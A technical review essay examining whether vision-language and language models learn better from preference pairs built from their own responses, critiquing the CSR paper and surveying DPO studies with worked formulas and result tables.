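Some researchers argue that labels from people and external models teach a target model less because they leave out that model's own preferences. They therefore object to the usual comparisons of human and model labels, which treat a label as good or bad regardless of which model learns from it. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* that both kinds of labeller leave out these preferences. Their method, CSR, trains vision-language models, which read an image and a prompt and answer in text. These models often hallucinate, meaning they describe things the image does not show.

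### Where the claim comes from

Zhou and colleagues say that preference data from GPT-4 or human annotators is expensive and, more seriously, "fails to capture the inherent preferences" of the target model. They conclude that the target can easily tell which response is the chosen one, which makes the pairs less effective. This conclusion needs more argument than they give it, because if the labels reflect someone else's taste, one might expect the target to find them harder to predict.

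Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, had proposed a milder version of this idea in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. Their method, POVID, uses a correct answer as the chosen response and produces rejected ones in two ways. GPT-4V adds plausible mistakes to the correct answer, and the target model also processes a noisy version of the image, which makes it fall back on patterns from its training text. After "there are a knife and", for example, it predicts "fork" although the picture shows a plate. The POVID paper calls these patterns "inherent hallucination patterns", and the method keeps generating new examples because they change during training. The paper also counts it as a strength that the model can easily distinguish a correct answer from a corrupted one, whereas CSR, later the same year, treats that ease as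 a defect.

By 2025 the claim had narrowed. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes human annotation as high in quality but slow, costly and limited in scale. It says that external models may miss the target's inherent preferences, but does not say this of human annotators. It also warns that a target model that labels its own responses will amplify its own biases. In the *Anyprefer* system, the target writes the responses and GPT-4o, an external model, judges them. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), restates the problem without mentioning preferences. It says that data made with help from people or GPT-4 may differ in distribution from what the target writes, which can lead the target to overlook image details. It also rates the data that models label for themselves as still relatively low in quality.

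### The evidence in CSR's appendix

CSR supports the claim with a short analysis of 500 samples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Zhou and colleagues used CSR's scoring to pick a best and a worst response from the model's own output. They then told GPT-4 to turn the best responses into bad ones by adding or changing objects, and to make the errors hard to spot. When they compared the probabilities LLaVA assigned to all these responses, LLaVA's own bad responses were easier to confuse with its good ones than GPT-4's bad versions were.

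This result concerns where the rejected responses came from. It doesn't test outside labels, because CSR's score determined the best response in both cases, and no person wrote or judged anything. It is also close to what one would expect, since a model's own samples are by definition text that it finds fairly probable. The researchers did not train a model on the two sets of pairs, so they could not check whether the model would learn more from the more confusable ones. They say the result only "partially supports" their view.

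### Three things the claim could mean

The claim could be about the responses, the difficulty of the pairs or the labels, and each version makes a different prediction:

| Possible problem with outside data | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are unlike what the target writes | Results improve when the target writes the responses, whoever labels them | Other models' responses, labelled just as accurately, train the target equally well |
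| The pairs are too easy or too hard for the target | The most useful pairs differ between targets, and choosing outside pairs of the right difficulty closes the gap | The same pairs work best for every target, or outside data does worse even at matched difficulty |
| The labels differ from the target's own judgement | On the same responses, the target's labels train a better model than people's labels do | People's labels on those responses train a model that is at least as good |

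Existing vision-language datasets partly separate the problem of unfamiliar text from the problem of judgements that are not the target model's own. Yu and colleagues list who wrote and who labelled the responses in each of the main ones. In LLaVA-RLHF, people labelled 10,000 pairs of responses from a LLaVA model, so the text should be fairly familiar to LLaVA-1.5 even though the judgements are not its own. In VLFeedback, GPT-4 judged responses from 12 different models, so both the text and the judgements come from outside. A developer concerned about unfamiliar text should therefore worry far more about VLFeedback than LLaVA-RLHF, while one concerned that the target's own judgement is missing should worry about both.

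A model's "own judgement" could mean the probability it gives to each response, or its answer when a prompt asks which of two responses is better. The two can disagree, since a model may often write a sentence that it would mark as wrong if asked. CSR uses the probability, while the competing self-rewarding method, adapted from earlier work on text models, uses the answer to a prompt.

### Can a pair be too easy for DPO?

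The DPO loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the implicit reward margin. Differentiating it gives the weight with which the pair pushes the margin up:

$$w(m) = -\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big] = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Every margin is 0 at the first training step, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Suppose that the target gives the two responses in one pair log-probabilities of −40 and −42, and those in another pair −40 and −90. The second pair is far more "distinguishable" in the sense of CSR's appendix, but DPO gives both the same weight at the start. Ease can affect the weight only once training has moved the margins apart:

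| Margin | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 means that the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed by 50 since training began. If each response is 100 tokens long and the two log-probabilities move by equal amounts in opposite directions, each changes by an average of 0.25 per token.

Pairs with equal weights can still produce different updates, though. The weight multiplies the gradient that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, and this gradient tends to be larger for text to which the model assigns a low probability. If a token has a probability of 1%, a small increase in its raw score raises its log-probability by 0.99 times that amount. At a probability of 90%, the factor is 0.1. The log-probabilities of improbable responses may therefore change quickly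 at first, which makes their margins grow and their weights fall sooner.

A falling weight is usually good, because a pair that the model has learned should stop influencing it. It does harm if the model has learned the wrong distinction. For example, if every rejected caption contained both an invented object and a turn of phrase typical of GPT-4, the target could widen the margin by avoiding the phrase, without looking at the image any more carefully. Once the margin reached 5, the pair would have about one seventy-fifth of its original weight and would do little more to teach the target about the objects. This is a more convincing argument against easy pairs than the one in CSR's appendix. It is also a reason to copy most of the correct answer into the rejected one, as POVID does, so that fewer irrelevant differences remain.

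Language models seem to have trouble ranking outside preference data correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure uses the model's probabilities alone, whereas DPO's margin measures how they change from the reference model. The reference models rarely ranked many pairs correctly on common preference datasets, and fine-tuning them on the chosen responses hardly helped. Most preference-trained models ranked less than 60% of pairs correctly. On one dataset, four well-known models scored 53% or 54% after a correction for length, little better than guessing.

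The opposite complaint, that many pairs are too hard, has more support. Chen and colleagues trained the Pythia 2.8B model with DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled data. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

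The falling weight helps explain this. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is $c$ higher than the chosen one's, DPO has to raise the margin to $\beta c$ before the order reverses. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the margin has to reach 1, where the pair still has a weight of 0.27. With $c = 50$, it has to reach 5, where the weight is only 0.007. A label that strongly contradicts the target's ranking therefore loses most of its influence before it can reverse that ranking.

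Hard pairs aren't necessarily better training data. In the examples Chen and colleagues examined, the easy pairs generally had less ambiguous labels, and the hard pairs were much longer. A developer who keeps only the hard pairs may end up with a larger share of ambiguous labels.

CSR's training results don't suggest that harder pairs improve the model more. Zhou and colleagues argue that their data improves over successive rounds because the chosen and rejected responses become more alike. The average gap between the two responses' scores fell from 0.033 in the first round to 0.025 in the second. But the model's average benchmark score rose by 4.4 points after the first round and by 0.7 after the second. Later rounds often bring smaller gains whatever the data, so these figures don't prove that easier pairs are better.

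### Whose preferences should the labels reflect?

One objection to the claim that labels should match the target model's own judgement is that preference training is meant to correct that judgement where it differs from people's. In RLHF, the reward stands for what people prefer. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) separates two signals in preference data that comes entirely from people. The responses define a probability distribution over the answers people give, and the judgements define a reward that reflects which answers people prefer. Neither signal is meant to describe the target model. If the target's preferences already matched people's, there would be little reason to train it on preference data. Zhou and colleagues accept this aim elsewhere in their paper, describing alignment as bringing a model's behaviour into line with human preferences.

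A result from Chen and colleagues shows what is at stake. If a share $\alpha$ of labellers prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and training optimises the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly, the final model's probabilities satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This formula already includes the target's own tendencies through the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes an accurate caption $y_1$ and a caption $y_2$ that mentions a fork that isn't in the image in a ratio of 45 to 55, and $\beta = 0.1$. If 55% of people prefer the accurate caption, the trained model will write it 86% of the time when it writes one of the two. If the labels instead come from the target, and it prefers each caption as often as it would write it, then $\alpha$ is 0.45 and the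 trained model will write the accurate caption only 10% of the time, so labels that match the target's preferences turn a slight tendency to hallucinate into a strong one.

The best reply treats the target's "inherent preferences" as its characteristic mistakes, such as expecting a fork beside every knife, and not as a guide to which response should win. On this view, outside data is inefficient when it corrects mistakes that the target would never make. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that DPO rarely reverses a ranking that the target strongly favours. If so, a correct label on such a pair may achieve less than one on a pair that the target ranks almost equally.

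The reply is plausible, but it supports a different claim. It gives developers a reason to collect the target's own responses and to use the target's judgement to help choose pairs it can learn from. Developers could still have people or an external model label those pairs, or label them by comparing the responses with a reference answer.

### How CSR works

CSR has the target write and score its own responses, but it adds an outside check. The check is CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a piece of text matches an image. Each round of CSR has five steps:

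1. The target reads an image and a prompt and writes several candidate first sentences.
2. CSR gives each sentence two scores. The first, $R_T$, is the probability that the target assigns to the sentence. The second, $R_I$, is CLIP's measure of how well the sentence matches the image.
3. It combines them as $R = \lambda R_I + (1-\lambda) R_T$, with $\lambda = 0.9$, and keeps both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring sentences.
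4. The target continues from those sentences, and the process repeats until the responses are complete. The response with the highest total score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.
5. The target trains on these pairs with DPO, using the model from the previous round as the reference.

Zhou and colleagues added an image score from CLIP because they expected a vision-language model to overlook the image both when it writes responses and when it judges them. Their proof that the score helps also assumes that the target relies too heavily on text. The method therefore treats the target's own preferences as faulty, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that outside labels fail to capture them.

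### The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B

The table below shows two of the 12 scores in CSR's main comparison. CHAIR-S is the percentage of image captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, so lower is better. LLaVA-W is a set of 60 varied questions about 24 images, and higher scores are better. The columns on who wrote and labelled the responses draw partly on the list by Yu and colleagues.

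| Training data | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | CHAIR-S | LLaVA-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 48.8 | 63.4 |
| VLFeedback | 12 models | GPT-4V | 40.3 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | A LLaVA model | People | 38.7 | 63.7 |
| POVID | Existing answers, corrupted by GPT-4V and the target | No one; the corrupted answer is always rejected | 35.2 | 68.7 |
| RLHF-V | A model called Muffin, with corrections by people | People | 29.7 | 65.4 |
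| Self-rewarding | The target | The target | 24.0 | 61.2 |
| CSR | The target | The target and CLIP | 21.0 | 71.1 |

The two methods in which the target writes its own responses do best on hallucination. Zhou and colleagues take CSR's lead over the outside datasets as a sign that self-rewarding better captures the target's inherent preferences. But LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V both rely on human judgement, and RLHF-V did nine points better with 1,400 examples of text less familiar to the target than LLaVA-RLHF did with 10,000 examples. In RLHF-V, people corrected specific errors in a response instead of choosing between two complete responses. The form of the feedback may therefore matter more than how familiar the text is to the target or how closely the labels match its judgement.

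Self-rewarding, the purest case of a model learning from its own judgement, also scored 2.2 points lower on LLaVA-W than the untrained model. LLaVA-W has only 60 questions, so that drop could be chance, but the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B also fell, from 70.7 to 65.6, after self-rewarding. The advantage of self-rewarding over the best human data is also mostly confined to hallucination. On the 100-point scale that CSR uses, the ten scores other than the two CHAIR measures average 67.4 for self-rewarding, 67.0 for RLHF-V, 66.3 for the untrained model and 69.2 for CSR.

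It is hard to attribute any of these gaps to the labeller, because the datasets also differ in size, prompts and images. CSR and self-rewarding used prompts that asked for detailed descriptions and complex reasoning, and detailed description is close to what CHAIR-S tests. CSR also trained for three rounds, while VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF each trained for one. After one round, CSR's CHAIR-S was 26.6, only 3.1 points better than RLHF-V. On 500 captions, chance can easily produce a difference of two or three points.

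The baseline figures raise a further doubt. Zhou and colleagues say they took most of them from their POVID paper, but the CHAIR-S values there are quite different: 66.8 for the untrained model, 54.0 for LLaVA-RLHF, 44.6 for RLHF-V and 31.8 for POVID. The other shared scores mostly agree. POVID beats RLHF-V by almost 13 points in the POVID paper but loses to it by more than five in the CSR paper. The newer numbers may come from a later revision, but they don't all fit the stated test set of 500 captions, since 29.7% of 500 is 148.5. If a change in the test conditions can reverse the order of two baselines, a gap of a few points between CSR and RLHF-V is weak evidence.

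Shorter captions explain little of the drop in hallucination. A model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects, but the 7B model's captions became about 6% shorter after three rounds, too little to explain a fall of more than half in CHAIR-S. The 13B model's captions became 20% longer, and its CHAIR-S still fell from 48.3 to 28.0.

The role of CLIP is a bigger problem for the claim about the target's preferences. CLIP is not wholly foreign to LLaVA, because Zhou and colleagues chose a version whose image encoder matches the target's. But its score is still a judgement from outside the target, and it accounts for much of the result. When the researchers varied $\lambda$, the weight on CLIP, they obtained these scores:

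| Weight on CLIP | Weight on the target's own probability | CHAIR-S | LLaVA-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28.2 | 68.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 21.0 | 71.1 |

This comparison is fairer than the one between datasets because the model, prompts and number of rounds stayed the same, although the scores also influenced which responses the target wrote. If labels worked better the closer they came to the target's own judgement, the top row should have done best, but it did worst on both measures.

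The target's own probability still helped when combined with CLIP. The 7B model averaged 67.5 over all the benchmarks with CLIP alone, 68.5 with the target's probability alone and 72.4 with both. For the 13B model, the target's probability alone barely raised the average, from 68.08 to 68.12, while the combination raised it to 71.95. CLIP measures whether a sentence fits the picture, not whether it answers the prompt well, so the target's probability presumably helps to filter out text that is relevant but badly written, a judgement that a human annotator or GPT-4V could also make.

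## Does a model learn less from responses that other models wrote?

A developer can test one version of Zhou and colleagues' claim fairly easily by training one copy of the target model on its own responses and another on other models' responses, with the same labeller judging both sets. A difference is plausible because DPO can fit a preference between two responses that the target would almost never write, yet leave its usual answers unchanged.

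### What a pair of improbable responses changes

Suppose the target model gives its usual answer to a prompt with probability 0.998, and each of two answers written by other models with probability 0.001. The labeller prefers the first outside answer to the second. If training cuts the probability of the rejected answer to 0.0001, the log-ratio between the two outside answers grows by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward margin rises to 0.23 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but fewer than one in a thousand of the model's outputs change. Even if training cut the rejected answer's probability to zero, which would also bring the loss to zero, only 0.1% of outputs could change.

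If the target instead gives each of two answers to a prompt half the time, the same gain of 2.3 moves their probabilities from 50% each to 91% and 9%, so about 41% of outputs change. The DPO loss is the same in both cases.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it doesn't determine which of them should move. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount. Widening the gap by 2.3 would lift the chosen outside answer from 0.1% to 0.3%, and widening it by 10 would lift it to 13%. Outside pairs can therefore change what the model writes, but only once training has widened the gap well beyond 2.3, and a pair's weight falls as its gap grows.

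Real networks have no separate score for each response, because the same parameters affect all of them. If the chosen outside answer is more careful than the rejected one, training may make the model's usual answer more careful too, even though that answer appears in no pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* offers a proof that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data, but that can't hold exactly for a network with shared parameters. The toy case, where each response has its own score, is closer to a lower limit on the effect of outside pairs. Any further effect depends on what the network learns from the difference between the two responses, which could be care or the writing habits of the model that wrote the chosen one.

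### Why the chosen response can lose probability

Shared parameters also explain how DPO can make the chosen response less probable. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

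$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows by $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. That can happen when the two responses have a lot in common and the rejected one has the larger gradient. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, then $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.6$. The chosen response changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so both fall while the gap widens by 1.8.

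In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs sampled from the model itself before preference training, and both responses became less probable. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended. They attribute the difference to Mistral's larger size and to UltraFeedback's responses being less alike. Lower similarity means a smaller $g_w \cdot g_l$ in the formula.

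In a small artificial problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that the lost probability went to responses outside the training data, which could be better or worse than those in it. But a fall in the chosen response's probability isn't a reliable sign of failure. In the Google DeepMind experiments described next, that probability fell in every kind of run, including those that produced the best models.

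### Fresh responses and fixed ones

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two ways of using the same preference data. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human annotators, first labelled a fixed set of response pairs. In offline training, a 770-million-parameter model learned directly from those pairs. In online training, a second preference model learned from them and then judged new responses that the model being trained wrote during training. Both methods used the IPO loss.

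The best online models beat the best offline models on all four datasets, by wider margins on summaries and helpful dialogue than on the other two. Two differences between the runs should have favoured offline training. The online runs used labels from an imitation of the original labeller, which were presumably less accurate, and Tang and colleagues tuned the offline runs more.

In a further experiment, the researchers saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them, so that only the order changed. On three of the four datasets, this did little better than training on the original fixed pairs. A little shuffling did no harm, but a lot removed most of the benefit. The responses therefore have to be close to what the model would write at that point in training, not just written by some version of it.

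Better responses didn't solve the problem either. The researchers took pairs of responses from the finished online models, which were far stronger than the starting model, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, but responses close to the starting model's own did help.

In another result that fits the toy case, the offline models learned to rank 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly. The online models stayed just below 50% but wrote better answers than the offline models did. A model can evidently learn to rank two given texts without getting better at writing its own.

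Experiments by Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fresh responses matter more when the target rarely writes good answers. They varied how many responses the target wrote before each set of updates. With larger batches, the later updates used older responses. The same reward model scored every response, so the labeller was fixed. When the task rewarded very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher responses brought faster progress. When it rewarded answers of typical length, which the model already wrote most of the time, freshness made almost no difference.

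Both studies are from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards, although Tang and colleagues found that the gap persisted as they made the target larger. Most of the studies' comparisons are between older and newer text from the target itself, so they are weaker evidence about text from unrelated models.

### Own responses in safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested text from other models directly. They took six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, built several sets of pairs from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, and trained each model on each set with DPO. They then sent the trained models 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. An answer rated 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the averages over the six models:

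| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who decided | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | Reward model | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from six small models | Reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Target | No one; GPT-4o always wins | 54% |
| Larger open model | Target | No one; the larger model always wins | 55% |
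| Original dataset's preferred response | Target | No one; the dataset's response always wins | 57% |

The large gap between 14% and 54% can't be attributed to outside text alone, because the GPT-4o pairs also replace the reward model's judgement with a blanket rule. The labeller is the same only in the three rows where the reward model picked both responses. In those rows, the target's own responses still did best, with 14% against 22% and 28%. Their lead over the 11-model pool was 10 to 15 percentage points for three of the targets but only two or three points for the others, and 100 prompts are too few to distinguish a lead that small from chance.

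None of the seven sets combined the target's own responses with human labels. The 26% for human-labelled pairs is close to the figures for outside responses chosen by a reward model. This suggests that the source of the text mattered more than the labeller, but the sets also contain different responses.

The ranking also depends on the safety measure. Wang and colleagues report a cruder keyword test, which looks for stock refusal phrases. By that test, attacks succeeded 54% of the time after training on the target's own responses and 36% of the time after training on the 11-model pool, the reverse of the order under GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, because the keyword test misses refusals in unusual wording, and models trained on different text may refuse in different words.

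The researchers also built the same kinds of pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained separate copies of the models on them. The source of the responses made almost no difference to scores on tests of general ability. This is limited evidence, because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions of knowledge and reasoning, and a model can write much better answers without scoring higher on them. The largest consistent difference was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and it favoured outside text. The models averaged 52% when the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and 46% when all the responses were their own.

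### When the source gives away the label

The researchers think the GPT-4o pairs failed because the models learned to tell GPT-4o's responses from the target's. The training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the target's own pairs. A simple linear classifier could also separate the two sets of responses with hardly any overlap. As with the earlier captions containing a phrase typical of GPT-4, a model that can rely on style doesn't need to learn the intended lesson, which here is what to refuse.

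Nobody has yet identified the particular cue. Wang and colleagues looked for it in the pairs that set the dataset's preferred response against one from the target model, Llama-2-7B. Attacks on the model succeeded 51% of the time with the original pairs, 49% after matching the average lengths of the two responses, 60% after removing formatting debris, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt. Across all their datasets, the safest models came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well, rather than the easiest or hardest to separate.

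He and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the same idea in *AIR*, and on general chat. They began with Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and paired one of its responses with one from another model. In the first version, a fixed labeller, Llama 3.1 70B, scored both, and either could win. In the other two versions, one source supplied every chosen response. The proportions of own and outside text were the same throughout:

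| Training pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either source can win | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Target's response always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Outside response always chosen | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

When another model's response was always chosen over the target model's own, training left the target slightly worse than before, even though the chosen responses had high scores and the rejected ones had low scores. The labels were presumably right in most of these pairs, but none of the chosen responses were in the target's style.

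*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports the opposite result from the same starting model. As in *AIR*, every chosen response came from outside the target model, and the target wrote every rejected one. Yet the target's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 12.7% to 37.6%. The results may differ because the target in this experiment kept writing new rejected responses as it changed, while those in *AIR* came from a set collected before training.

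The paper's own mathematics shows why that could matter. While the margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so DPO lowers the log-probability of each rejected response about equally. If the current model wrote those responses, the average push is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The pushes against the rejected responses cancel out, leaving something close to ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen ones. The experiment supports this, because plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. With a fixed set of rejected responses, the pushes stop cancelling as soon as the model changes, and they never cancel if the set was picked for low scores. Training then keeps pushing the model away from its own earlier style. This explanation is likely but not established, because the two experiments also differ in prompts and benchmarks.

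### Mixing sources, and the quality of the chosen response

He and colleagues also compared pairs drawn from different mixes of sources. For each prompt they collected four responses from the target and four from other models, then built the same number of pairs in each condition and matched the differences in score. On a 100-point scale, pairs with one response from each source beat pairs of outside responses by an average of 1.4 points and pairs of the target's own responses by 2.6. The labeller was the same in all conditions, so this is direct evidence against using only the target's text.

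However, this result may have more to do with the quality of the responses than with their familiarity. The researchers matched the gap between the two scores in each pair but not how high the scores were, and the other models included much larger ones. In a separate experiment, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 out of 9 gave results 9.4 points better than pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. If the target model's best responses were often mediocre, that alone would have put its own pairs at a disadvantage.

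*What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The researchers had one reward model score five responses to each prompt. When they always rejected the worst response, raising the chosen response from second-worst to best increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always chose the best response, changing the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

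They then replaced some of the data with responses from the target:

| Quality of chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

A small share of the target model's own text helped, mostly when the chosen responses were good, and doubling that share gave no further gain. With high-quality chosen responses, accuracy on school mathematics rose by about one point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by about two. Work by He and colleagues cites Tülu 3 as support for on-policy responses, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites it when warning that too many of them can make training unstable.

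These findings seem to contradict those of Tang and colleagues, whose small model gained almost nothing from a much stronger model's responses, but the experiments differed. In Tang and colleagues' work, both responses in each pair came from the stronger model, so they were probably close in quality and far from anything the small model would write. The 8-billion-parameter model in the later work learned from pairs with wider gaps in quality, and it had already been extensively fine-tuned on good answers. Another model's response may help only if the model being trained is nearly able to write it.

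### Pairs from two other models

Some developers use preference pairs that contain none of the target's text and need no labeller. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports DPO on pairs made entirely of weak models' responses, in which the chosen response is merely better than the rejected one. The target was again Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. When Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data relied on much stronger models. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote them, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 5.5 points, although that Llama model is worse at mathematics than the target was before DPO.

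This is hard to square with the idea that the chosen response sets a ceiling. A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows how a model can exceed it. If DPO reaches its optimum and the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the trained model satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_w(y \mid x)}{p_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of $y$ among the chosen and the rejected responses. Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses is right 60% of the time, the one that writes the rejected responses is right 30% of the time, and the target starts at 70%. The ratio is 2 for right answers and 0.57 for wrong ones, so with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the target's odds of being right by 3.5. The target ends at 89%, far above either teacher. A lower $\beta$ would in theory push it further still,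 though real training stops well short of the optimum.

The comparison with Tülu 3 changes both the responses and the labelling rule, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that a target can learn from responses worse than its own. As in the failed experiments above, knowing which model wrote a response is enough to predict its label perfectly. The outcome may have been better here because neither response is in the target's own style, so a shortcut based on style wouldn't push the target away from that style.

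*Like Father, Like Son* (Jung, Park and Jung, 2025) applies a similar rule to existing data. Its method, KARMA (ZEBRA in a later version), ranks the models behind UltraFeedback's responses by their average score on six benchmarks. It then pairs responses from models with high or similar scores and marks the higher-ranked model's response as chosen, without judging individual responses. Models trained on the best version of the resulting dataset averaged 0.31 on five tests, the same as models trained on UltraFeedback's response-by-response labels. Two other versions averaged 0.29.

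That tie is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because the method changes both the responses in each pair and the source of the preference labels. The tests are also mostly multiple-choice and overlap with the benchmarks used to rank the models. Jung and colleagues report accuracy of only about 40% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, which is poor for models of this kind whichever data they trained on.

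### Conditions that favour each source

The target model's own responses are the better choice when it can already write a good answer but doesn't do so reliably. Sampling then yields both good and bad answers of the kind it actually gives, so training on labels for them changes a large share of its output. The case for using its own responses is strongest in safety training, where a model can usually refuse but has to learn when to. The responses should come from a recent version of the target, which means collecting new ones as it improves.

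Sampling from the target model doesn't help if it never produces a good answer. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in eight attempts for only about 15% of such problems. For the rest, the developer needs a correct response from another source, ideally one not too different from what the target could write. Outside responses also make sense when a developer has no budget for labels but can pair responses from two models of clearly different strength.

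For general chat, the best-controlled evidence supports mixing good responses from the target model with good responses from other models. The developer should make sure that the target's responses win some pairs and lose others. A dataset in which a stronger model always beats the target is cheap to build, but it has produced some of the worst results.

If the target model writes the responses, people, an external LLM, a reward model or the target itself could still label the pairs. Sampling from the target does affect the cost, because new responses have no labels yet. At the earlier estimates, labelling three rounds of 60,000 pairs would cost $234,000 to $279,000 with people and about $1,800 with an external LLM.

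## Is a preference pair that helps one model useless or harmful to another?

Most methods of filtering preference data give each pair a single score, so a developer can filter a dataset once and reuse it for any model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that a pair that helps one model may harm another. Their experiments show that DPO can improve considerably when the target model helps choose the pairs. Their evidence for harm is much weaker, and they did not run the experiment that would show whether different models need different pairs.

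### Measuring what one pair contributes

The direct way to value a pair is to train the model with and without it, then compare the two results on validation pairs held back from training. For 5,000 pairs that would take 5,001 training runs. An influence function estimates the same difference from gradients, using the fact that training moves a model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. Zhang and colleagues calculate

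$$I(d) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta; d)$$

where $\ell(\theta; d)$ is the loss on pair $d$ and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on the validation pairs. (The full formula also accounts for the curvature of the loss, which is too expensive to compute for a language model.) A small training step of size $\eta$ on the pair changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\, I(d)$, so positive influence means that the pair should help.

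Suppose a model has only two parameters, its validation gradient is (2, 1), and a pair's gradient is (1, 1). The influence is 3, and a step of 0.01 lowers the validation loss by about 0.03. In another model with the same validation gradient, the same pair might have the gradient (−1, 1). Its influence would then be −1, and training on it would raise the validation loss. Under this formula, a pair can therefore help one model and harm another, but the formula doesn't measure how often this happens.

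### Why pairs of medium influence helped most

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the pairs with the highest influence are the best training data for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for influence, sorted them by score into three equal groups, continued DPO on each group separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

Training on the low-influence group raised the test loss and pushed the average margin below zero. Training on the medium-influence group steadily lowered the loss and increased the margin. With the high-influence group, the loss fell and then rose, although the average margin kept growing.

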